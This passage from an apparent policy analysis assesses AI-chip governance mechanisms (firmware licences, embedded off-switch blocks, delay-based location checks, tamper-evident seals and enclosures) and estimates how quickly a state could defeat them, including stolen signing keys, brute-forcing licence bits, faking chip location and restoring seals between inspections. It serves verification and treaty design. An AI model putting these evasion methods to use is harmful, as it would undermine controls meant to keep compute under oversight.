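In Petrie's 2025 design, a chip has thousands of security blocks, each of which generates its own nonce and keeps its own allowance. The circuitry a block controls can be as simple as a switch that routes data. Petrie budgets 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Most of each block's budget goes to the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate.

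He mainly has in mind a non-state group with hardware expertise and perhaps $1 billion, trying to unlock chips covertly. His "ambitious" case is a state that has the chips and attacks them openly. A breakout is the ambitious case, so his confidence that chips can resist the non-state group doesn't automatically apply to it.

### Where the designs can fail

| Failure | Firmware licence | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switches |
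|---|---|---|---|
| Logic flaw | Class break | Class break | Class break of all blocks with the same design |
| Stolen signing keys | Class break | Class break, if the thief has enough keys for a quorum | Class break of all chips that accept the keys |
| Physical alteration | Per-chip bypass, possibly a quick one | Separate work on each enclosure | Per-chip bypass with up to thousands of edits |
| Compromised manufacture | Class break of the affected chips | Class break of the affected units; also AI chips diverted before the processor is fitted | Class break of the affected chips |

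Physical alteration is the only row that can produce a long rollout.

A logic flaw is a mistake in the design or code that lets someone get past the check without altering the hardware. In the firmware design, a single flawed release is enough to allow this, because the manufacturer has signed it and it will run on any chip whose stored minimum version still permits it, even after a corrected version comes out. To prevent this, authorisers would have to insist that owners raise the minimum version each time a flaw is corrected.

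FlexHEG's code would be open to outside reviewers, but its processor can enforce many kinds of rules and so needs more code than one that only checks licences. Petrie's blocks are much simpler, but their logic is fixed in the circuit, so nobody can patch a flaw after a chip leaves the factory, which is the reason for mixing several block designs on one chip.

### Stolen signing keys

A state that stole the authoriser's private key could easily forge licences. With 10,000 blocks on each of 80,000 chips, it would have to sign 800 million licences per renewal, which ordinary servers could do in hours. It could first test the key on one chip in a laboratory, without sending the authoriser a request that might alert it.

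Petrie proposes dividing the signing authority among several parties. How much this helps depends on who holds the keys. If three governments hold one key each and any two can issue a licence, a government planning a breakout already has one key and needs to steal only one more. In an agreement between two powers that requires both signatures, each power also needs to steal only one key. With nine keys and the two-thirds threshold that Petrie gives as an example, a government that holds one key would need to steal five more.

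Raising the threshold makes it easier for a few parties to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. The keys also have to survive accidents and sabotage, because no chip could receive another licence if every copy were destroyed. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

His 2025 design also fixes the public key permanently in the chip's circuitry, to prevent anyone from replacing it with their own. If somebody steals the matching private key, the authoriser can't make existing chips reject it.

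Firmware licences depend on a second key, which the manufacturer uses to sign firmware. Whoever controls it can release a version that doesn't require a licence. Petrie considers theft and corrupt employees, but a government with jurisdiction over the manufacturer may need neither. The United States could order Nvidia to sign unrestricted firmware, while China would have to steal the key or find a flaw. A firmware licence on Nvidia chips would therefore restrain China considerably more than the United States, and Chinese negotiators would presumably recognise this. FlexHEG reduces the problem by requiring a quorum for updates to the guarantee processor, and the embedded blocks avoid it because they run no updatable firmware.

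### Physical alteration

Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can sometimes defeat secure boot by disturbing a chip's power supply while it checks the firmware's signature, although common defences include repeating important checks. In 2024, Petrie expected that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to apply reliably to thousands of chips. This was a guess about difficulty and did not include an estimate of the time needed per chip.

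Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They assess each mechanism against the most capable states, which would have physical access to the chips and perhaps billions of dollars to spend on subverting verification. They judge firmware licences very unlikely to be secure against such states unless the parties add tamper-evident measures such as cameras.

Cameras would make it risky to open servers while the state is still pretending to comply. They would not reveal a forged licence, which looks like any other file, and they would not slow technicians once the state stops hiding its work. When estimating breakout time, it seems prudent to assume that a firmware licence adds little rollout delay against a major state. Its main advantage is that it could be available within a year.

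Petrie argues that the redundancy of the embedded blocks reverses the attacker's usual advantage. An attacker normally has to succeed only once, but here has to succeed thousands of times on the same chip. This is a good argument about physical edits, but it doesn't apply to the other three rows of the table, where one success can open every block of a design.

Ansari thinks the transistor budget "appears tight". Smart cards and payment terminals use a good deal of circuitry to resist physical attack, including detectors for power disturbances and measures that keep secrets from leaking through timing or power consumption. Petrie recommends some of these protections himself, but the signature circuit alone uses 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors.

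Protections would make each block larger, as the objection says, but the chip has room for larger blocks. If each block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would use 2.5% of an H100's transistors. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners might accept a 5% increase in cost to satisfy regulations, so a chip maker could probably afford this. Alternatively, 2,000 of the larger blocks would fit in the original 0.5%. Petrie's main block also needs less protection than a smart card because it has no secret to leak. Ansari's point is stronger for the variants that store secret keys, and for attacks that cause errors in the check itself.

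Ansari also considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips individually. But a $1 billion budget for unlocking 10,000 chips would allow $100,000 per chip, several times the price of an H100, and Scher and Thiergart assume states might spend even more. Cost alone probably wouldn't stop a determined government, which is more likely to be limited by how many suitable instruments it has and what share of the chips survives.

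### Compromised manufacture

Ansari thinks states pose a greater danger in the supply chain, where one alteration during design, fabrication or packaging can affect an entire production run. A state that did this would own chips whose licence checks had never worked properly.

Petrie proposes that auditors examine the final design, then take apart and image a random sample of finished chips. If somebody had altered 1% of a large production run, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. The auditors would still have to recognise the alteration among billions of transistors, which is probably the harder part.

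If FlexHEG's guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip, a state could also divert chips before anyone fits the processor, and the chips would work without restrictions. Petrie and colleagues suggest cryptographically pairing each AI chip with one processor so that the chip can't run without it, but this requires the chip maker's help.

### A licence check without cryptography

The blocks without cryptography in Petrie's design are a precaution in case a state has secretly found a way to break one of the algorithms. Each block would store 10,000 secret bits, and the authoriser would keep a copy. The block would randomly select 50 positions, and a valid licence would have to contain the correct bits for all of them.

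These blocks would renew their licences about once a month, and Petrie allows for roughly 100 licences over five years. Each reveals 50 bits, so an owner who recorded them all would eventually know up to 5,000 of the 10,000. Faced with a new request, the owner would then know about 25 of the 50 bits and would have to guess the other 25. The number of combinations is

2²⁵ = 33,554,432

With a delay of one second per guess, trying all 2²⁵ combinations takes 388 days, which is the source of Petrie's figure of about a year. On average, the search would find the right combination halfway through, after 194 days. For a new block with no known bits, trying every combination would take 2⁵⁰ seconds, or about 36 million years.

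A successful guess gives the attacker just one licence, valid for about a month. But every block on every chip could run its own search at the same time, so the search would take no longer for 80,000 chips than for one.

The estimate of a year applies only to guessing licences and assumes that the block works as intended. A laboratory might instead read the stored bits from the circuit or alter the block so that it no longer checks licences. A thief might take the authoriser's copy of the bits. For a million chips with 10,000 such blocks each, that copy would be about 12.5 terabytes, small enough for one large hard drive.

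Even for guessing, the calculation assumes a limit on new requests. Some requests contain far fewer unknown bits than others, so an attacker who could draw new ones freely would need weeks at most, on average. The one-year figure is therefore one input for one kind of attack on an old chip, not the bypass time of the whole design.

### A proposed licensing law

In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic US representative, told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill the following year requiring licences to operate advanced chips. According to Infobae's account of the interview, each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The account doesn't mention a usage meter, and without one a chip might keep running indefinitely after passing one check.

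Foster also cosponsors the Chip Security Act, which would help the government locate chips but would not let it disable them. The act came closer to becoming law in December, when the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The licensing plan goes further, but was still only an announced intention.

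Its immediate target would be chips smuggled to China, so an American authority would presumably issue the licences. This system would not hold the United States to a treaty, but it could save time later, because Petrie expects the same licence format and approval process to work for both firmware and stronger hardware. If the chips stored the American authority's public key in firmware, an update could replace it with keys that several governments control, but no update could replace a key fixed in the chips' circuitry.

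## Location verification

Checking where a chip is requires much less new hardware than enforcing a licence on it, and Nvidia already offers its customers a tool for the purpose. In delay-based verification, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, times the signed reply and works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be. The signal has to cover the distance twice. If it travels at speed v and the reply arrives after time t, then

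distance ≤ v·t/2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. Each extra millisecond raises the limit by 150 km in a vacuum and 100 km in fibre.

Internet traffic mostly runs through fibre, so 1,000 km is a reasonable limit on how far away a smuggler's chip could be. A state could build a chain of microwave towers, whose signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so 1,500 km is a safer limit for a state's chip.

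The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take indirect routes, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign. The landmark can repeat the check and keep the fastest reply, but it can't safely subtract a typical signing time. If it allows three milliseconds for signing and the owner gets it done in one, the chip could be 300 km farther away than the landmark calculates.

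An owner can easily hold a reply back, which makes the chip look farther away. Making it look nearer would require an early reply, and the chip can't sign a random number that it hasn't received yet. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near, but a slow one may mean only that the network is busy. With several landmarks, each reply places the chip somewhere inside a circle, and the chip has to be where all the circles overlap. Added delay only makes the circles larger. (This protection disappears if the software treats each delay as an estimate of the true distance and picks the point that fits best, because an owner could shift that point by delaying some replies more than others.)

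Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

### Why the key has to stay in the chip

The landmark measures the distance to whichever device signed the reply. Someone who copied a chip's secret key could put it on a cheap computer in the approved data centre and run the real chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem for on-chip location checks, and researchers have extracted keys from other hardware designed to protect them. Without the key, a computer near the landmark would not help, because it would have to forward each random number to the distant chip and wait for the answer.

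Even if every chip has its own key, someone has to keep the list of real chips' public keys, and whoever controls that list could add a key that no chip holds. In an agreement between the United States and China, an American company would initially control the list for Nvidia chips.

Physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have tested a way to verify a device's location without trusting the equipment there (Help Net Security, *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows*, 2026). Two stations 195 metres apart sent random instructions, timed to arrive together, to a device between them. The device used the instructions to measure one of a pair of entangled photons. Nobody can copy the photon's state for an accomplice without disturbing it, and the disturbance shows up in the statistics. Scott Glancy, one of the physicists, thinks practical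 use is more than a decade away. Even then, the method would prove only that some device is at the claimed place. A state that owned the building could put a suitable device there and move the AI chips elsewhere, so each chip would still need a secret key to identify itself.

### Chips that leave their permitted country

Researchers developed these proposals mainly to enforce American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that smugglers usually buy the chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship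 them on.

Suppose a buyer registers chips at a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in the city requires a reply within 5 milliseconds. A chip that replies in time must be within 750 km of the server, because no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds, or about 25 over fibre, and would fail the check however good its network connection was.

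Location is harder to verify near a border. To show that a chip has not crossed a border 150 km away, even a landmark next door to the data centre would need a reply within one millisecond, including the signing time. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the chips. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with the $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China in three months of 2025, by the Financial Times' count.

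A larger gap is that a chip can't respond to a location check while it is in a box. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that delay-based checks reveal little during shipping and storage, and much of the diversion happens in transit. Many smuggled chips would never report a location at all, so the authority has to treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate.

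In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a comparison of physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, explained the results in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks, which CSET calls ping-based, met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. CSET recommends ping-based checks, supplemented by a small number of inspections.

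Feldgoise expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET was choosing a tool for export enforcement, where the opponent is typically a smuggling ring rather than a state with its own laboratories.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses a program that customers install on their own servers to send data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can't switch a chip off. Nvidia demonstrated the location feature privately in late 2025, and an Nvidia official said at the time that it estimated a chip's position from communication delays to Nvidia-run servers, TRT World reported. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the tool would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline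 to use it.

Nvidia has since made the tool harder to decline. In early November 2026 it was reportedly requiring Southeast Asian cloud providers to use the tool if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that, according to Nvidia, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells). Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought more than six times that many H100s into China.

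Nvidia's announcement gave no starting date and did not explain how the audits would establish location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company also disclosed no penalties. A shell company set up to resell chips would presumably avoid posing as a cloud provider.

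TecnoAndroid also reports that the tool supports three generations of chips but uses cryptographic attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 belongs to the oldest, Hopper, so its location report may be only as trustworthy as the customer's own server. Developers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, so the chip itself does not prevent location verification.

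### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require tracking of exported chips. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). After the December agreement to attach it to the final version, Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Eastland notes that Congress has done so every year for half a century.

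The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, The Standard reports. According to Infobae, a company could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip. That is considerably looser than CSET's recommendation, since inventory tools did not meet CSET's criteria and a sworn statement depends on the signer's honesty. The act's effect will depend on which methods the department accepts.

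The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", a phrase a former congressman repeats in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had already asked for a full feasibility review. Some critics also thought the bill's deadline of 180 days after enactment was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years.

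The sponsors reply that the technology already exists. According to Infobae, Foster said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. On the deadline, Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already built into its processors, and IAPS thinks a software-based system could take as little as six months.

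The sponsors now have the stronger case on feasibility, since Nvidia itself is requiring customers to use a tracking tool. The association's description of the technology as "untested" is fairer, because running the software on 100,000 GPUs whose owners cooperate doesn't show how well it would work against an owner trying to fake a chip's location.

People also disagree about whether tracking would lead to remote control. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, claims that the bill forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the act as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

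Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that even perfectly accurate location tracking wouldn't show who is using a chip or for what. A GPU in Singapore may be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

### Chips that a state already holds

The same limitation makes location verification almost useless for delaying a breakout. Suppose location checks are the only mechanism on the 80,000 chips that the state in the worked timeline needs for its three-month run. The chips are already in the state's own data centres, so it can start the forbidden run there while every chip keeps sending correct replies from its permitted location. The state has nothing to bypass, and overt breakout still takes three months. If it blocks the replies, the other parties may learn that something is wrong, but the chips keep working.

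Location checks could show that a state had moved its chips from a monitored data centre to a hidden one, but only if the move was long enough. With a round-trip limit of 2 milliseconds, the chips could be anywhere within 300 km of the landmark. Scher and Thiergart consider it an advantage that the method reveals only a chip's general location, since governments may not want to disclose exact sites, but this also means a short move could go unnoticed. Light travels a kilometre and back in under 7 microseconds, so to notice a move across a city, the verifiers would need a landmark at the site itself and a signing time predictable to within microseconds, and a camera or a seal on the door would probably be simpler.

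Location checks might shorten the covert head start a little, because sample chips that a state takes to a laboratory would either report a new location or stop reporting. But if the laboratory is in the same city, the checks would not reveal the move, and a few dozen chips that stop reporting could be mistaken for ordinary failures.

A location check can delay a breakout if a chip's operating licence depends on it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators could eventually lock or slow down chips in restricted places. The delay would then be the time needed to bypass the licence, but a state that left its chips where they were would keep passing the location check. An agreement could change this by keeping the chips in a neutral country. The state would then have to bring them back before using them for a breakout at home, and the checks could show the move once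 the chips were switched on again.

Location verification probably adds more to breakout time by limiting how many chips a state can collect outside the agreement. Epoch AI's low estimate for smuggling into China is 290,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the 80,000 chips in the example. A state with a hidden stock of that size would not need to unlock any governed chips.

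## Tamper-evident enclosures and seals

Licences, meters and location reports all depend on hardware that the owner could alter. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, there is no known way to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. Inspectors therefore can't tell by examining a chip whether it has been altered, and have to rely on the enclosure around it. If nobody has opened the enclosure since a trusted party closed it, the chip inside is probably unaltered.

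### How an enclosure senses an intrusion

An electronic enclosure surrounds the protected part with something that is hard to get through without disturbing it. The first generation used a mesh of fine conductors. A sensor continuously compares the mesh's electrical resistance with a recorded value, and drilling or cutting through the mesh changes the resistance, which triggers a response. Some hardware security modules, which are sealed devices for storing and using cryptographic keys, respond by deleting those keys. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a version that broadcasts radio waves inside the enclosure and senses changes in how they reflect.

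These designs need power all the time, including during shipping, so they usually need a battery. The designer also has to decide what happens when the battery runs out. If the sensor stops, an attacker can wait for that and then open the enclosure. If the device treats a loss of power as tampering, an honest owner can lose a working chip because of a flat battery.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids the problem by deriving the key from the enclosure itself. Manufacturing leaves small random differences in capacitance, the ability to hold electric charge, across the mesh. The device uses them in three steps:

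1. When it starts, it measures the capacitances and computes a key from their pattern.
2. It uses that key to decrypt its other secrets, which it stores only in encrypted form.
3. While it runs, it keeps monitoring the mesh and deletes the key and the decrypted secrets if it senses tampering.

Cutting the mesh while the power is off changes the capacitances, so the device computes the wrong key the next time it starts. It needs no battery because there is no unencrypted secret to erase. (Some chips derive a PUF key from their own memory cells, but that key would survive an attack on the enclosure.)

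Temperature also changes the capacitances. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma, because the device has to tolerate ordinary changes in its environment and still react to an attack. The more change it tolerates, the more likely it is to miss a small intrusion. AI chips heat up and cool down a lot as their workload changes, so an enclosure around them would probably need a fairly wide tolerance.

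A passive seal, such as a wire loop, bolt or adhesive label, has no electronics. An inspector checks its condition and serial number.

### Delay and evidence

Seals record entry, whereas locks resist or delay it, as Johnston (2005) explains in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*. Cutting a seal off therefore doesn't defeat it. The attacker must also reseal the container, with the original seal or a counterfeit, and avoid detection.

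A state that no longer cares about detection can cut the seals. The 80,000 chips in the worked example would fill 1,112 racks of 72 chips each. At a minute per rack, one technician could cut every seal in less than 19 hours, so seals add almost nothing to rollout time. A state that still wants to avoid detection has to restore each seal well enough to pass inspection.

The delay from an electronic enclosure depends on what its tamper response erases. If it erases only the key that signs attestation reports, the chip can still compute. The other parties can no longer verify the chip's reports, but a state in open breach does not need them to. To delay such a state, the response has to remove something the chip needs to run, or destroy the chip.

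*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that responds to tampering by wiping the signing key. It can also blow many microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the AI chip. O'Gara and colleagues mention more violent options, such as a thin reactive layer that destroys the silicon. Destructive responses reduce the share of chips that survive a per-chip bypass. If that share fell from 80% to 50% in the worked example, rollout would take 267 days instead of 167, and the state would need a stock of 160,000 chips.

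No enclosure or seal helps against a bypass that leaves the hardware alone, such as a forged licence.

### The Los Alamos tests

The largest body of public evidence on seals comes from a team led by Roger Johnston at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia report that they learned how to defeat all 94 seals they studied. A press release from the laboratory gives defeat times from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes.

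By 2006 the team had studied 244 seals in detail and developed 393 successful attacks on them. One well-practised person, working alone with low-tech methods, could defeat any of the seals. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, gives these figures for the fastest attack on each:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
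| Extra cost of attacking another seal of the same design | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals took little longer to defeat than cheap ones. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds to the defeat time on average. High-tech electronic seals did not do substantially better than cheap mechanical ones.

The time and money needed to defeat each additional seal are especially important for a breakout. At the median figures, one person could open and restore a seal on each of the 1,112 racks in about 13 hours, with $100 worth of supplies. Once an attacker knows how to restore a seal of a given design, repeating the attack takes almost no time or money, so a weak design can suffer something very like a class break.

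An attack counted as a defeat only if it reliably fooled the inspection procedure used in the field, or a recommended or typical procedure where the team had no specific application to test. The evidence that attacks met this standard is uneven. The team showed it in blind or double-blind tests with real users or inspectors for 7% of the attacks, and in less formal tests for another 7%. For 52%, users accepted that the attack would work after a demonstration or briefing. For the remaining 34%, the team relied on its own judgement. The figures are therefore more reliable as estimates of how quickly someone can open and reclose a seal than as evidence that a well-trained, suspicious inspector would miss the tampering.

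The team had studied seals for 15 years, and its members included physicists, mechanical technicians, an artist and a former car-body repairer. Johnston says that becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than devising it. But a state could recruit people with similar skills and give them more time and better equipment. The team never needed high-tech tools, even for seals used in nuclear applications.

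Better procedures would help a good deal. Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60% of the attacks and feasible but more demanding ones to another 27%. Most of the simple ones changed how people install and inspect a seal rather than the seal itself. He recommends showing inspectors many samples of attacked seals and having them practise.

Certification laboratories test hardware security modules, but there doesn't seem to be a comparable public study of how long skilled attackers take to defeat a large sample of them. O'Gara and colleagues write that nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on the high-performance chips used for AI training. An enclosure with a sensing mesh might resist a state for far longer than a seal would, but without such tests, any estimate of how long would be largely a guess.

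### Seals under a treaty

Some of the seals the team defeated protect nuclear material. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) report quickly defeating at least 20 seals then in nuclear use, all with low-tech tools. Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, published after Johnston had moved there, says about 19% of the 244 seals play a role in nuclear safeguards. These laboratory results don't show that any government has secretly defeated a safeguards seal.

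Seals are harder to rely on under a treaty than in ordinary security, because the suspected cheat owns the building and the inspectors are away much of the time. Johnston and colleagues add that inspectors are sometimes allowed only to watch while the site's own staff attach or remove the seals. The staff could then leave a seal partly open or swap it for another. Data-centre operators would probably also be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors handle their servers.

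Johnston's team thinks conventional seals have a basic flaw, which is that they must preserve evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives. This gives the attacker time to hide the evidence or make a fresh counterfeit. The team proposes an "anti-evidence" seal instead. At installation, inspectors store secret information in the seal that shows it hasn't been opened, and opening it immediately erases that information. The attacker then has no evidence to hide and doesn't know what information a counterfeit should contain.

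The parts for one prototype seal, the Time Trap, cost less than $8. When someone opens the container, the seal displays the time and a secret code for that minute, and erases all the codes for later times. If somebody secretly opens the container on Monday, the seal can't show the correct code when an inspector opens it on Friday, because it erased that code on Monday. The inspector can also report the code to headquarters as proof of having checked the seal. The team built nearly two dozen similar prototypes. The claims about their advantages still come mostly from the designers, and Johnston expects that it will always be possible to defeat any seal.

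A PUF enclosure works on much the same principle, because the secret survives only as long as the enclosure is intact. If the chip uses that secret to sign regular messages, the other parties can check the enclosure from abroad. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests challenging the hardware every few seconds. Johnston and colleagues had a similar idea for nuclear shipments, with a monitor that sends a few bits a minute to report that all is well. An attacker can block an alarm, but blocking this signal is itself suspicious, although a cut cable would also stop it. Remote checks would matter most between visits, when a conventional seal gives no information.

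### Heat, links and repairs

Most research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas an AI chip consumes hundreds of watts. All of that heat has to get out through the enclosure. If a layer of material lies between the chip and its cooler, the chip's temperature rises by

ΔT = P·d/(k·A)

where P is the power, d is the thickness of the layer, k is its thermal conductivity and A is the area the heat flows through. Take a mesh on plastic film 0.1 mm thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree and an area of 50 square centimetres. A device that uses 20 watts would become 2°C hotter, which is easily tolerable, but a 700-watt chip would become 70°C hotter. Designers would therefore need a better conductor, or they would have to put the cooler inside the enclosure and protect the openings for pipes or air.

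Enclosures also need openings for data links. Chips in a training cluster exchange data at very high speed, so fast cables have to cross the boundary of any enclosure smaller than the cluster. An attacker might also leave the chip intact and rebuild the system around it. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in data centres. To counter this, they suggest having components check one another's identity and stop working in new combinations.

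A larger enclosure exposes more chips to a single break-in, but it makes cooling and cabling easier because pipes and cables cross the boundary in fewer places. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers enclosures around pods of many hundreds of chips, shipping containers and entire data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. That link is fast enough for running a text model but too slow for joining a large training run. An enclosure around such a group would need only slow cables to the outside.

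Repairs are a problem at any size. If a site with 80,000 chips had as many interruptions per chip as Meta's Llama 3 run, and a quarter of them required opening an enclosure, there would be about 11 openings a day. Inspectors would have to attend each one or trust the owner's explanation, and a state could use genuine repairs to hide tampering.

The simplest solution is to leave failed chips in place until the next inspection. If 8% of chips failed each year and inspectors came every three months, on average about 1% would be out of use. That seems tolerable if one failure doesn't stop the other chips in the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues also warn about false alarms, which could interfere with training in a cluster of thousands of chips even if each enclosure rarely raised one.

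### Cameras and other sensors

Monitoring the room avoids most of these engineering problems and works with existing chips. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes adding infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers, and monitoring the doors and other routes used by people and equipment. Inspectors might be on site intensively during setup, then return for repairs, random checks and investigations of any suspicions.

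These sensors can detect someone working on a server without revealing what its chips compute, so a government may accept them more readily than monitoring of the computations. The parties still have to choose carefully what data leaves the site. Measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can leak the data it is processing, although aggregated readings don't carry the same risk. Even a timestamped recording of a loud noise could help an adversary locate a secret military site.

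The suspected state can also physically reach any camera in its data centre. Johnston and colleagues found that designers of nuclear monitoring equipment rarely gave it serious tamper detection, and they believed that much surveillance hardware was highly vulnerable to spoofing. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore proposes overlapping sensors, each with its own secret key, so that an attacker would have to spoof all of them.

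### The case for tamper evidence

Ansari argues for tamper evidence by dividing attackers into three groups: companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states. For the first two, bypassing a mechanism only has to cost more than complying with the rules. Some states, however, have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits or reverse-engineer it completely, so expecting hardware to resist them indefinitely is unrealistic. Against a state, Ansari therefore wants attacks to leave evidence that inspectors can find by visiting the site, cutting open sample chips or noticing inconsistencies in a chip registry. Nuclear inspectors likewise try to detect the diversion of material rather than make it physically impossible.

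Johnston supports part of this argument by rejecting the term "tamper-proof", which he says implies an invincibility that is unlikely and impossible to prove. Petrie and Aarne would rely on tamper evidence only where inspectors have access and misuse does not have to be prevented immediately.

The argument is convincing about what a treaty should require, but it can make tamper evidence sound easier than it is. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes both tamper resistance and tamper evidence as very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend heavily. In the Los Alamos tests, attackers quickly removed or hid the evidence that seals were supposed to preserve. A treaty that relied on tamper evidence would need the same kind of hostile testing as one that relied on tamper-proofing.

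Even an imperfect seal can be good at exposing a large rollout. Suppose inspectors check every rack but recognise a restored seal only 5% of the time. A state that opens two racks to obtain laboratory samples has a 90% chance of escaping notice (0.95²). If it opens 223 racks to unlock 16,000 chips, its chance is about 1 in 90,000 (0.95²²³). This assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent. If the state has a counterfeit that inspectors can't distinguish from the real seal, all 223 will pass. Varying the seals' design or secret contents from rack to rack would help prevent one good counterfeit from working everywhere. Seals are therefore likely to limit a secret rollout more than they shorten the covert head start.

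All of this depends on inspectors being allowed in often enough. Suppose they visit every 90 days and the state begins a per-chip rollout the day after a visit. At 480 working chips a day, it would have freed 43,200 of its 80,000 chips by the next visit. The other parties would have about 168 days left before the training run ended, compared with 258 if they had noticed on the first day. If the state could free all its chips in a week by opening whole racks, it would finish a three-month run only eight days after the inspectors returned. Unannounced visits would make it much riskier for the state to time its work this way, and cameras or enclosures that report continuously could reveal the work within hours. But trusted people must install and maintain those systems, and a government can refuse them entry.

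## How long comparable hardware restrictions lasted

Nobody has yet tried to defeat the governance mechanisms on a large stock of AI chips, but companies have sold many other devices with restrictions that the owners wanted to remove. Like a state attempting a breakout, these owners have the hardware and can usually get more to experiment on. The closest case involves Nvidia chips.

### Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate limiter

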